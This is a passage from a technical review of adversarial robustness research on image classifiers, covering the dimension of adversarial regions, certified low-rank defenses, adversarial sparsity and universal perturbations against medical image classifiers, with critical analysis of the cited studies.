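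| Images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Samples from a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracy from 0% to over 70%, the region's dimension fell as robustness rose, and the squared distance from a noise image to the region rose from almost zero to about 600. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples exist because the regions are so large that every image lies close to all of them. They also concluded that a network can't become robust until the dimension of its regions falls to match human perception.

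### What the dimension estimates leave standing

The comparison with human perception is biased against the networks because photographs of cats are a small part of what people would recognise as a cat. People still see a cat when every pixel of a photograph has faint noise, so the human region also extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The nearest-neighbour estimate is especially sensitive to this, because faint noise can dominate the smallest distances. Faint noise doesn't affect the participation ratio, but strong noise around the object raises it. A critic added noise to natural images and got both methods to estimate about 250 dimensions for the human region, the same as the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

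The estimates for networks depend just as much on where the search starts. When the same critic started from images of a single colour, the participation ratio fell to about 3 and the nearest-neighbour estimate to about 13. The published figures fit this objection, since a million images of random noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the samples from the standard network. A tiny change is enough to make that network confident, so its samples are still mostly the noise they started from.

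This is a serious problem for the claim that networks' regions have thousands of dimensions and human regions about 20. It also weakens the evidence linking dimension to robustness. In a more robust network, the search has to move further from its starting point and erases more of the starting noise, which can itself lower the participation ratio. A region can also have many dimensions but little volume, so dimension alone doesn't show how much of the input space it fills.

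The distance measurements are more reliable. All 18 networks were tested from the same kind of starting images, so those images can't explain why standard networks needed much smaller changes. The random slices also don't depend on how samples spread out. But Fort and colleagues found the opposite link between dimension and robustness. In their experiments, models with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions. They used a different definition of dimension and tested a different kind of robustness, so neither study provides a single number that predicts adversarial robustness.

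### Directions the data never use

Networks may have so many harmful directions because their training data cover only a small part of the input space. Melamed and Yehudai (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data that lie exactly in a linear subspace. Training changes a network's first-layer weights only along that subspace. The weights in the other directions keep their random starting values. These values don't affect the network's output on the data, but they let an attacker change the output by perturbing inputs in those directions. Using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights reduced this vulnerability.

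*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) showed that the weakness can remain even after training has converged. In the paper's model, the data form clusters, each with a small random shift outside the d dimensions that carry the useful information. The network learns these shifts along with the useful signal. On ordinary test data, the extra weights only add harmless constants to the network's output, but an attacker can change those constants by perturbing the input.

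For two-layer networks, Haldar and colleagues proved upper bounds on the size of the perturbation needed. As the gap between the number of input dimensions and d grows, the L∞ size of a successful perturbation outside the data directions shrinks towards zero. Its L2 size levels off and can be about as large as that of a perturbation within the data directions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that failures occur only outside the data directions.

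The researchers estimated that CIFAR-10 photographs have between 9 and 32 dimensions, depending on the method. One method, the nearest-neighbour estimate, is sensitive to noise. They then put grey borders around MNIST digits, which widened the gap between the number of inputs and the number of dimensions without adding information. A three-pixel border raises the number of inputs from 784 to 1,156. Networks trained on images with wider borders failed under smaller L2 perturbations, though the effect eventually levelled off.

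They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at different resolutions. Increasing the image size from 64 to 320 pixels a side raised the number of inputs from 12,288 to 307,200, while the estimated dimension of the data stayed at about 30. The high-resolution networks were more vulnerable to L∞ attacks. This result is weaker evidence than the border experiment, because a fixed L∞ limit allows a perturbation five times as long in L2 at the higher resolution.

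These results matter for perturbation sets built from the principal components of ordinary photographs, because these sets leave out the directions in which the photographs vary little, where training constrains the network least.

### A low-rank model with a full certificate

The low dimension of photographs can still help if the model uses it. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) projected the 1,024 values in each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image onto that channel's top 200 principal components before classifying the image. The classifier then ignores any part of a perturbation outside those components, so a certificate for the part inside covers the whole L2 ball.

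Their certificate comes from randomised smoothing, in which the model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes receive shares p_A and p_B of the answers, no perturbation shorter than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice the tester estimates the shares from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability. With shares of 90% and 10%, r is about 1.28σ. More noise gives a larger radius, as long as the model can still recognise the picture. Noise confined to 200 of 1,024 dimensions can have a σ about 2.3 times as large for the same total length.

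At a radius of 1.0, Awasthi and colleagues certified at least 35% of CIFAR-10 test images with a model that classified about 65% of unchanged images correctly. With the previous best method, a model that certified as many classified only about 50% of unchanged images correctly. The older method did better at very small radii, because the projection discards some useful detail.

An L2 certificate also implies an L∞ certificate, but the radius is normally √3,072 (about 55) times smaller. Awasthi and colleagues reduced this factor to about 30 by choosing the projection carefully. Their reduction applies to perturbations measured in cosine patterns (the coordinates that JPEG compression uses) rather than in pixels.

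The projection changes the model, so unlike a test that only restricts the perturbations, the certificate requires no assumption about which perturbations an attacker will choose.

### How much of the perturbation set is harmful

Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between an input with one harmful perturbation and an input with billions. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose a measure that does, called adversarial sparsity. For L2 perturbations, it works as follows:

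1. Pick a random direction u.
2. Use PGD to look for a successful perturbation of length ε within an angle α of u.
3. Find the smallest α that works, by binary search.
4. Average the result over 100 random directions.

For L∞ perturbations, the search starts from a random pattern that moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. It then counts how many randomly chosen values the attacker must control to make the pattern succeed. In both versions, a higher number means harmful perturbations are rarer. Olivier and Raj average only over inputs that have at least one harmful perturbation.

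An undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an L2 sparsity of 0.180 radians, so a harmful perturbation lay within about 10 degrees of a typical random direction. Random noise still almost never changes the answer. If the score were linear, fewer than one in 10²² random perturbations of that length would do so, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the gradient.

Adversarially trained models had L2 sparsities between 0.515 and 0.590. But these figures may provide little information beyond the margin. For a linear score in many dimensions, the sparsity is almost exactly arcsin(m/ε), where m is the input's margin and ε is the maximum perturbation size. If the margins of the vulnerable inputs were spread evenly between 0 and ε, the average sparsity would be about 0.57, which is within the measured range.

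When a defense leaves robust accuracy at 0%, sparsity is the more informative measure. A defense that removed 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image would still have 0% robust accuracy. The table compares three defenses that process the image before the network receives it. All three and the undefended model had 0% robust accuracy.

| Defense | Accuracy on unchanged images | L2 sparsity | L∞ sparsity |
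|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74.0% | 0.147 | 77.7 |

Under L∞ attacks, JPEG compression and smoothing seem to remove some harmful perturbations, but they considerably reduce accuracy on unchanged images. Under L2 attacks, none of the three methods helps. The L∞ gains might be smaller than they look, because preprocessing can make gradients less useful to the PGD search, and any failure the search misses raises the measured sparsity.

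Sparsity also depends on how the harmful perturbations are arranged. Olivier and Raj give the example of a model that fails whenever a particular pixel gets brighter. Half of all perturbations to this model's input are harmful, but a random direction that darkens the pixel may be far from any of them, so the average sparsity makes the harmful set look smaller than it is.

### Finding failures and fixing them

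A few directions can be enough to find failures even when a great many others contain them too. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested this by running PGD on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a new random selection of pixel values for each image. The attack's success rate dropped substantially only when it could change fewer than about 10% of the values. For a perturbation set with k of the d dimensions, the success rate depended almost entirely on

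ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

for Lp norms with p greater than 1. An attacker limited to 10% of the dimensions therefore needs about 3.2 times the L2 budget, or 10 times the L∞ budget, for the same success rate. The L2 figure is what the alignment of a random subspace predicts.

If nearly any large random subspace contains failures, fixing a model's failures in one of them leaves failures in the others. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) tests this directly on CIFAR-10 by comparing networks trained against perturbations in the top principal directions of the data with networks trained against perturbations outside them. It attacks both with PGD in the whole L2 ball. Training in the top directions made networks more robust than standard training did, but less robust than full adversarial training did. Training outside the top directions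 did not improve robustness.

That result is consistent with the idea that networks are weak in directions the data never use, because an attacker needs only one failure. If training removes the failures outside the data directions, PGD can still use those inside. A test limited to the training subspace would miss them and could make an ineffective repair look successful.

Training against perturbations in a well-chosen subspace can protect a network from small perturbations. Johnson and Rim computed a subspace for each image and trained networks against perturbations within it. These networks were as robust as networks trained with 40-step PGD at relative L2 budgets of up to 0.012, and as robust as those trained with three-step PGD at budgets of up to 0.02. At larger budgets, PGD training gave better results.

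## One perturbation for many medical images

Most of the evidence so far comes from everyday photographs. In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, Koga and Takemoto (2021) tried a very small shared perturbation set on medical images. They looked for a single pattern that would mislead a classifier on most skin photographs, retinal scans or chest X-rays. They built the pattern only from low-frequency waves and searched for it using only the classifier's outputs.

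### The case for coarse patterns

The waves come from the discrete cosine transform, which writes a d-by-d image as a weighted sum of d² fixed patterns. At row i₁ and column i₂, the pattern numbered (j₁, j₂) has the value

cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d],

multiplied by a constant that gives the pattern length 1. All four numbers run from 0 to d − 1, and j₁ and j₂ count the half-waves down and across the image. Low numbers give broad, smooth shading and high numbers give fine texture. The patterns are at right angles to one another, so the coarsest ones span a shared subspace that a tester can write down without seeing any model or data.

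Coarse patterns carry most of what identifies the content of a photograph, which is why JPEG compression works. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, reasoned that networks trained on photographs should therefore respond mainly to coarse patterns. They restricted a white-box attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 to the lowest 28 of 224 frequencies along each axis, which leaves 1/64 of the dimensions. The attack still succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 1.6 times as long as without the restriction. In a random subspace of the same size, they would need to be about eight times as long as without the restriction. The success rate was 95.5% with 14 frequencies per axis and 56% with seven.

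Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used the same patterns in SimBA, the query attack mentioned earlier. SimBA adds a small amount of one pattern to the image and keeps the change if the model's confidence in the correct class falls. If not, it subtracts the pattern instead, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to another one. After T steps of size ε, the perturbation is at most √T·ε long.

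On ImageNet, SimBA needed a median of 582 queries with coarse patterns and 944 when it changed single pixel values. But in targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong answer, the coarse version failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

Other work on photographs gave mixed support for the choice. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) found that directions computed from adversarial perturbations did no better than the cosine patterns in a SimBA-style search. But in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), an unrestricted gradient attack beat the low-frequency version on an undefended network. Low-frequency attacks did well against defended models, apparently because the defenses did not protect against perturbations at those frequencies.

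### A hill climb over many images

Koga and Takemoto changed SimBA so that each step has to help across a whole set of images.

1. Start with a blank perturbation δ and record the class C(x) that the model gives each image x.
2. Pick a coarse pattern at random and add or subtract a fixed amount of it.
3. If the result is larger than the size cap, project it back to the allowed set. Call the result δ′.
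4. Query the model on every image with δ′ added. Keep δ′ if it lowers the model's total confidence in its original answers, that is, if Σ p(C(x) | x + δ′) < Σ p(C(x) | x + δ).
5. Repeat until every answer has changed or 5,000 rounds have passed.

A step may make some images harder to fool, as long as the total falls. In a targeted attack, the total confidence in the chosen class must rise instead.

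The skin photographs had seven classes, including melanoma and ordinary moles. The retinal images were optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, and they had three disease classes and a normal class. The X-rays had two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia. For each dataset, the researchers attacked Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16 networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the medical images.

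All images were 299 by 299 pixels, and the search used the lowest 28 frequencies per axis, or 784 of the 89,401 patterns in each channel. The finest of these patterns has stripes about 11 pixels wide. Guo and colleagues had also kept 28 frequencies per axis in their most successful restricted attack, but on 224-pixel photographs. The limit on the perturbation's size was 4% of the average image norm for skin photographs and X-rays, and 8% for OCT scans.

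Koga and Takemoto built the perturbations from 1,000 skin photographs, 800 OCT scans and 200 X-rays, and measured fooling rates on the remaining test images. As a control, they used random patterns of the same size containing all frequencies. This control is rather easy to beat, since Guo and colleagues had found that coarse random noise changes a network's answer much more often than ordinary noise. Random mixtures of the same 784 patterns would have shown how much the search itself contributed.

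The search also takes many queries, because every round sends the whole image set through the model once or twice. For skin photographs, 5,000 rounds take 5 to 10 million queries. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that the SimBA paper quoted for Google's image service, that would cost $7,500 to $15,000. Koga and Takemoto argue that this matters little because an attacker pays once and can reuse the pattern on any image. The search can also use fewer images. A pattern built from 100 skin photographs still fooled two of the networks on more than half of new images, and ResNet50 on about 30%.

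### Where the coarse search worked

The table compares the coarse search's fooling rates with those of a stronger attack. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, had already made universal perturbations for the same datasets and networks. They used gradients, all frequencies and the full training sets, which were about 7 to 10 times as large as the image sets in the coarse search. Both attacks had the same caps on perturbation size, except that the gradient attack on OCT scans had a smaller cap of 6%.

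| Images and network | Random pattern, L2 | Coarse search, L2 | Coarse search, L∞ | Gradient attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, Inception V3 | 13.6% | 78.8% | 65.6% | 92.2% |
| Skin, ResNet50 | 11.1% | 71.9% | 33.9% | 91.9% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 5.3% | 76.6% | 38.9% | 87.6% |
| OCT, Inception V3 | 1.6% | 31.7% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| OCT, ResNet50 | 1.3% | 5.5% | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| OCT, VGG16 | 0.7% | 40.9% | 75.1% | 72.4% |
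| X-ray, Inception V3 | 2.1% | 41.8% | 44.1% | 81.7% |
| X-ray, ResNet50 | 5.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% | 72.6% |
| X-ray, VGG16 | 1.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8% |

On skin photographs under the L2 cap, the restriction weakened the attack only slightly. Without access to gradients, the coarse search fooled every network on more than 70% of images. Under the L∞ cap, it fooled ResNet50 on only 33.9% of images and VGG16 on only 38.9%. On OCT scans, the search worked better under the L∞ cap than under the L2 cap, where it did barely better than random noise against ResNet50.

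Part of this reversal comes from how the researchers set the caps. OCT scans are mostly dark, so their average L2 length is small, but nearly every scan has some very bright pixels, which determine its L∞ norm. An 8% cap therefore allows an average change of about 4 brightness levels per pixel under L2, but up to 20 levels at every pixel under L∞. For skin photographs, the figures are about 6.6 and 9.5. On OCT scans, the L∞ search could use perturbations up to five times as long as the L2 search could, which probably explains much of the jump from 5.5% to 69.3% on ResNet50.

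The L∞ perturbations also don't strictly belong to the coarse set, because the L∞ cap clips the peaks of the waves, which adds higher frequencies. Only the perturbations in the L2 column lie entirely in the low-frequency subspace.

### Why the X-ray results stop near 50%

On the X-rays, the perturbation made two of the three networks useless by causing them to classify almost every image as pneumonia. Half of the images already had that label, so their predictions didn't change and the fooling rate stopped at about 50%, which makes the attack look only partly successful. Accuracy also fell to about 50%, no better than a coin toss.

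No single perturbation can raise a linear classifier's fooling rate well above 50%. If the score is w·x + b, adding δ changes every image's score by the same amount, w·δ. That can push normal images over the boundary into pneumonia or pneumonia images into normal, but not both. A higher fooling rate requires a perturbation that raises the score on some images and lowers it on others, which is possible only if the score is nonlinear. The gradient attack found such a perturbation for Inception V3, with a fooling rate of 81.7%, but reached only 49.8% on VGG16.

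The hill climb can easily get stuck once nearly every image looks like pneumonia. The total confidence can then fall further only if pneumonia images start to look normal. A step in that direction tends to make the normal images look normal again too, which raises the total, so the search rejects it.

The same arithmetic applies to the other datasets. Pushing every image into one of C equally common classes gives a fooling rate of 1 − 1/C, which is 75% for the four OCT classes. The OCT results between 70% and 75% are close to this maximum. Moles make up about two thirds of the skin photographs, so pushing every image into "melanoma" would give a fooling rate of about 89%, compared with about 33% for "mole". A fooling rate of 50% on X-rays may therefore mean a more complete failure than 70% on skin photographs.

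A tester who ignores this ceiling can also misjudge how much retraining helped. Hirano and colleagues retrained the Inception V3 X-ray network on perturbed images five times and made a new universal perturbation after each round. The fooling rate fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but under the last perturbation the network called most images normal, including those with pneumonia.

### Where it failed

The coarse search pushed more than 90% of OCT scans into one disease class on every network, and more than 90% of X-rays into pneumonia. It was much worse at getting images classified as normal. The next table gives the share of images that the network called normal. Without any perturbation, that share is about 25% for OCT scans and 50% for X-rays. The gradient attack used an L2 cap of 6% on OCT scans and 2% on X-rays. The coarse search used caps of 8% under L∞ and 4% under L2.

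| Images and network | Random pattern | Coarse search | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCT, Inception V3 | 27.2% | 27.3% | 84.1% |
| OCT, ResNet50 | 28.3% | 28.6% | 84.9% |
| OCT, VGG16 | 26.5% | 25.1% | 32.4% |
| X-ray, Inception V3 | 54.4% | 67.1% | 96.1% |
| X-ray, ResNet50 | 57.6% | 53.8% | 95.7% |
| X-ray, VGG16 | 51.5% | 97.4% | 95.6% |

Koga and Takemoto suggest that the search had too little information, and that unbalanced data may have contributed. If most images already belong to the target class, the model's total confidence in that class can hardly rise. That might explain why attacks towards "mole" did little on skin photographs, but not the results on the OCT and X-ray sets, which had equal numbers of images in each class. Another possibility is that a fixed pattern can add something resembling disease to any scan, but to hide disease it must cancel a feature whose location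 varies between scans.

A search like this can fail because no shared perturbation of the allowed size exists, because one exists but needs finer patterns, or because a coarse one exists and the search missed it. The gradient results rule out the first explanation for most of these failures. On OCT scans, the gradient attack found a shared L2 perturbation that fools ResNet50 on 71.2% of images, while the coarse search reached only 5.5% even though it was allowed a larger one. A tester who ran only the coarse L2 search would have reported that the network was nearly immune. For VGG16 on OCT scans, even the gradient attack barely raised the share of images classified as normal, so an effective shared perturbation of the allowed size may not exist.

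The other two explanations are harder to choose between. The gradient attack differed from the coarse search in its use of gradients, its range of frequencies and its number of images, and any of these could explain the gap. On photographs, restricting an attack to coarse patterns made perturbations about 1.6 times as long, while the coarse search on OCT scans had a cap only 1.33 times as large as the gradient attack's, so possibly no coarse pattern under the cap would have worked. But a hill climb that changes one pattern at a time can also stall when better combinations exist. Running the gradient attack inside the coarse subspace would distinguish the two explanations. If it fooled ResNet50 on 70% of scans, the hill climb would explain the gap, and if it stayed near 5%, the restriction would. Neither paper reports such a test.

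### A shared pattern made of fine detail

A later study found a shared perturbation that a coarse search would almost certainly have missed. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven large networks trained on microscope images of tissue. Other programs use the features these networks compute to recognise tissue types or tumours. The researchers trained one pattern on 900 images to make each image's features as different as possible from the original features. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 20 brightness levels, and training took about 13 minutes.

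On new images, the pattern cut the accuracy of a nine-class tissue classifier built on the network UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also reduced accuracy on the six networks not used to train it, from 97.2% to 25.5% on one and from 96.4% to 48.7% on another. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

Hirano and colleagues had seen little such transfer. On average, their L2 perturbations for Inception V3 fooled networks of other designs on about 45% of skin photographs, 10% of X-rays and 2% of OCT scans. However, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* showed that an attacker without medical images can make a perturbation from everyday photographs when the classifier learned from such photographs before its medical training.

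Wang and colleagues' pattern consists mostly of fine detail, and a filter that removes high frequencies largely restored accuracy. They then trained a second pattern with the filter in place, and accuracy dropped sharply again on all seven networks. These networks therefore have harmful shared perturbations at both fine and coarser scales. This doesn't justify a set as narrow as Koga and Takemoto's, though, because the filter in Wang and colleagues' main test kept about the lowest 45% of frequencies along each axis, judging by the optical resolution they give, compared with 9% in the coarse search.

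### A search that found nothing

Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, reported the opposite result for a different kind of model. A vision-language segmentation model takes an image and a written description and marks the pixels that show what is described. The researchers adapted one such model, CLIPSeg, to three kinds of medical image and attacked each image separately. They say in the abstract that they also looked for a universal perturbation for medical images but did not find one.

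The paper gives no search procedure, size limit or results for this attempt, and its conclusion lists universal perturbations as future work, so the attempt was probably preliminary. The paper also doesn't define success. A segmentation can get worse by any amount, whereas a classifier's answer either changes or doesn't, so "none found" has no clear meaning without a threshold for how much worse the segmentation must get.

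Their attacks on single images are better documented and give reason to doubt the search. The Dice score measures how well the marked region overlaps the correct one, with 100% for a perfect match. On images of the bowel, 40 steps of PGD lowered the score from 88.8% to 71.3% with an L∞ budget of 0.01, but only to 79.2% with a budget of 0.03. A competent search can't do worse with the larger budget, because it allows every perturbation the smaller one does. On skin photographs, a single gradient-sign step did more damage than 40 steps of PGD at all four budgets. An attack with these problems could easily miss a universal perturbation, which is usually harder to find than one for a single image.

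Wang and colleagues found that a universal perturbation's effect can depend heavily on the method used to make it. UNI2-h kept 67.2% accuracy when they used a simple gradient-sign method, compared with 12.3% under their own attack. Perturbations made separately for each image reduced accuracy to 0% on those images but left it at 95% on new ones. Success on single images is therefore weak evidence about whether a search will find a shared perturbation.

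A failed search is evidence that no perturbation exists only if the search would probably have found one. Testers can check this by running the same procedure, with the same budget, on a similar model known to be vulnerable. Results on related models make it unlikely that either segmentation or the use of text prevents shared perturbations. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) presents a universal attack on SAM2, a general model that segments images and video from user prompts. Earlier attacks had failed on SAM2, partly because the prompt directs the model to a particular region, so the researchers designed a perturbation to work across different prompts.

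Medical vision-language models can be vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues added their pattern to images for CONCH, a pathology model that matches images to written descriptions. CONCH's accuracy at choosing the right description fell from 79.1% to 69.8%, even though they had not used it to make the pattern. The drop was much smaller than on the networks without text, and CONCH classifies images rather than segmenting them. The result therefore makes a shared perturbation for CLIPSeg plausible but does not show that one exists.

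## Why small changes flip medical classifiers

A narrow search can succeed because a model's failures may lie in only a few directions, or because they may lie so close to each image that even a badly chosen search reaches them. Research on medical images has concentrated on how small a perturbation can be and still change a diagnosis. Much of it starts from the claim that medical classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs.

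### The comparison behind the claim

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained three ResNet-50 networks, each pretrained on ImageNet, to sort medical images into two classes. The first classified retinal photographs by whether they showed diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer. The second distinguished chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung from those with no finding, and the third distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions.

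The researchers ran four white-box attacks in an L∞ ball and counted any wrong answer as a success. FGSM takes a single gradient-sign step of the full perturbation budget. BIM takes 40 smaller steps, and PGD takes 20 from a random starting point. The fourth attack, a version of C&W, also takes 20 steps but directly lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 1/255, which is one brightness level.

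| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| C&W | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Ma and colleagues also tested chest X-ray classifiers with a perturbation budget of 0.3/255, a change so small that rounding to an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it. PGD still cut a two-class network's accuracy to 0.6%, and FGSM cut it to 16.3%. A four-class network did worse, with 0.1% under PGD and 3.0% under FGSM.

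Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than photographs, which they say often require a budget above 8/255. But they took that figure from earlier work on targeted attacks. A targeted attack on ImageNet must produce one chosen class out of 999 wrong ones, while an attack on a two-class classifier only has to produce the other class.

Untargeted attacks on photographs need far smaller perturbations. In the experiments by Savostianova and colleagues described above, PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 changed 99.7% of a standard ImageNet network's predictions. An L∞ budget of 1/255 allows perturbations about six times as long, so an ordinary ImageNet network would probably also fail on nearly every image at that budget. The comparison therefore doesn't show that medical classifiers are more fragile.

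The chest X-ray network is also an odd example. Its AUC, roughly the chance that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was only 61%, and guessing gives 50%. A network with 94% accuracy and such a low AUC probably labels nearly every image healthy. Its collapse under attack is therefore weak evidence of how a network that can recognise the disease would behave.

### Texture and gradients over wide areas

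Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for why the classifiers they tested were fragile. One is that medical images contain fine biological texture. They mapped how strongly each pixel affects the loss and found that the sensitive area was much larger on some medical images than on photographs. Small changes to texture unrelated to the disease could therefore change the classifier's output.

This explanation works best for L∞ attacks. If a gradient is spread evenly over n pixel values, an L∞ attack with budget ε lowers a linear score by ε√n times the gradient's length. Spreading a gradient of the same length over four times as many pixel values therefore doubles the drop. Under an L2 budget, the drop depends only on the gradient's length. Medical networks could therefore look more fragile than photograph networks under L∞ attacks but not under L2 attacks.

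The size of the sensitive area also limits the matrix rank of a perturbation, but only loosely. A perturbation confined to a lesion 30 pixels high has at most 30 nonzero rows, so its rank is at most 30. One that covers a whole 224-by-224 image can have a rank of up to 224. Irregular texture may well raise the rank, but a wide perturbation can also have a very low rank, like the rank-1 stripes described earlier.

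Ma and colleagues also used the explanation method Grad-CAM to highlight the image regions that most influenced the networks' predictions. Attacks on medical images moved the highlighted region from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. In a photograph of a cat, it moved from the ear to the face. These maps describe the network's response to a perturbation and don't show whether the perturbation itself has low rank.

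### Oversized networks

The second explanation, which Ma and colleagues consider more important, is that ResNet-50 is too large for these tasks. They moved images by up to 8/255 in each of two directions at once, one from the network's own gradient and one from separately trained networks. The loss rose steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs. They attribute the steepness to using a complex network for a simple task, but they didn't test a smaller network.

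In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained a plain five-layer network and four ResNets from scratch on X-rays, skin photographs and OCT scans. Each classified about 95% to 97% of unchanged images correctly. The table shows their accuracy under PGD, with perturbation budgets apparently in brightness levels.

| Images and budget | Five layers | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
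|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Skin, 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 43.6% |
| OCT, 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 36.1% |

The five-layer network was far more robust at these budgets. Networks with almost the same accuracy on the same X-rays can differ by more than 80 points under attack, so fragility is evidently not a fixed property of medical images. But Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budgets that showed the largest gaps, so the differences in the table are larger than is typical.

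It is less clear that size is the cause. The five-layer network uses wide 7-by-7 filters and doubles their number at each layer, which gives it about 8.5 million weights. That is a third as many as a standard ResNet-50, but still not tiny. The network also lacks the shortcut connections that all the ResNets have. Among the ResNets, going from 20 to 50 layers made no difference on OCT scans and slightly improved accuracy on skin photographs.

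The pattern was even less clear after adversarial training. ResNet-8 then beat ResNet-50 on X-rays (82% to 61%) but lost to it on OCT scans (47% to 68%). On ImageNet, *From Attack to Defense* (2024) found that neither the number of layers nor the number of parameters alone determines vulnerability, and that the network's design also matters.

A steep loss surface shows that an image lies close to the decision boundary in the two directions plotted. It doesn't show how many other directions are equally steep, or whether different images share them. A small network might be more robust than a large one and still fail in just as many directions.

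### Label sharpness

Another explanation looks at the data instead of the network. Photographs of cats and trucks look very different, while a scan with a small tumour can look almost identical to a healthy one. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measure this with a quantity they call label sharpness. For a task with labels 0 and 1, it is the smallest number K for which

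|y₁ − y₂| ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂. The left side is 0 when the labels match and 1 when they differ. K is therefore one divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels.

To estimate K, Konz and Mazurowski drew 1,000 images from each dataset, half from each class, and found the closest pair with different labels. They used seven radiology datasets, including brain MRI, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, and four datasets of ordinary images, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. K was typically 0.00025 for the medical datasets and 0.0001 for the others, so the closest pair with different labels was about 40% as far apart in a medical dataset. Because the estimate depends on a single pair, one mislabelled scan that resembles another could change it greatly.

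They then link sharpness to robustness with a theorem. As the training set grows, the steepness of a network that fits it perfectly approaches K, the steepness of the labels themselves, and the guaranteed distance from an input to the decision boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/K. This distance is a lower bound, so a smaller value allows the network to be more fragile but doesn't mean that it is. The argument that the network's steepness approaches K also covers only realistic images, not the directions in which the data never vary, where an attacker may find the easiest failures.

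The measured values suggest that similarity between classes can't fully explain why small changes flip these classifiers. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a sharpness of 0.00025 means that the closest two images with different labels are 4,000 apart, or about 10 brightness levels per pixel value in a 224-by-224 colour image. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image would still label the training images correctly after changes of up to half that distance, or about 5 levels per pixel value. The networks of Ma and colleagues failed after changes of one level or less, though on different datasets.

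Konz and Mazurowski trained six kinds of network on all eleven datasets and measured how much FGSM raised the loss. The loss usually rose more on sharper datasets. The correlation ranged from 0.77 for ResNet-18 at a budget of 1/255 to 0.18 for ResNet-34 at 8/255. With only eleven datasets, a correlation below about 0.6 could plausibly be due to chance, and only eight of the 24 correlations were above that. The medical datasets tended to be more vulnerable, which supports the claim better than the borrowed ImageNet figure does, because the researchers ran the same attack on both kinds of image. But FGSM is a weak attack, and Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other differences between the datasets may contribute.

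If a dataset's labelling is sharp, at least one healthy image is close to a diseased one. Sharpness doesn't depend on whether all such pairs differ along one shared direction or each pair differs along its own. Konz and Mazurowski also estimated the dimension of the datasets themselves, and the ranges for medical and ordinary datasets overlapped. Neither sharpness nor dimension is a reason to use a smaller perturbation set for medical images.

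### The dispute over chest X-rays

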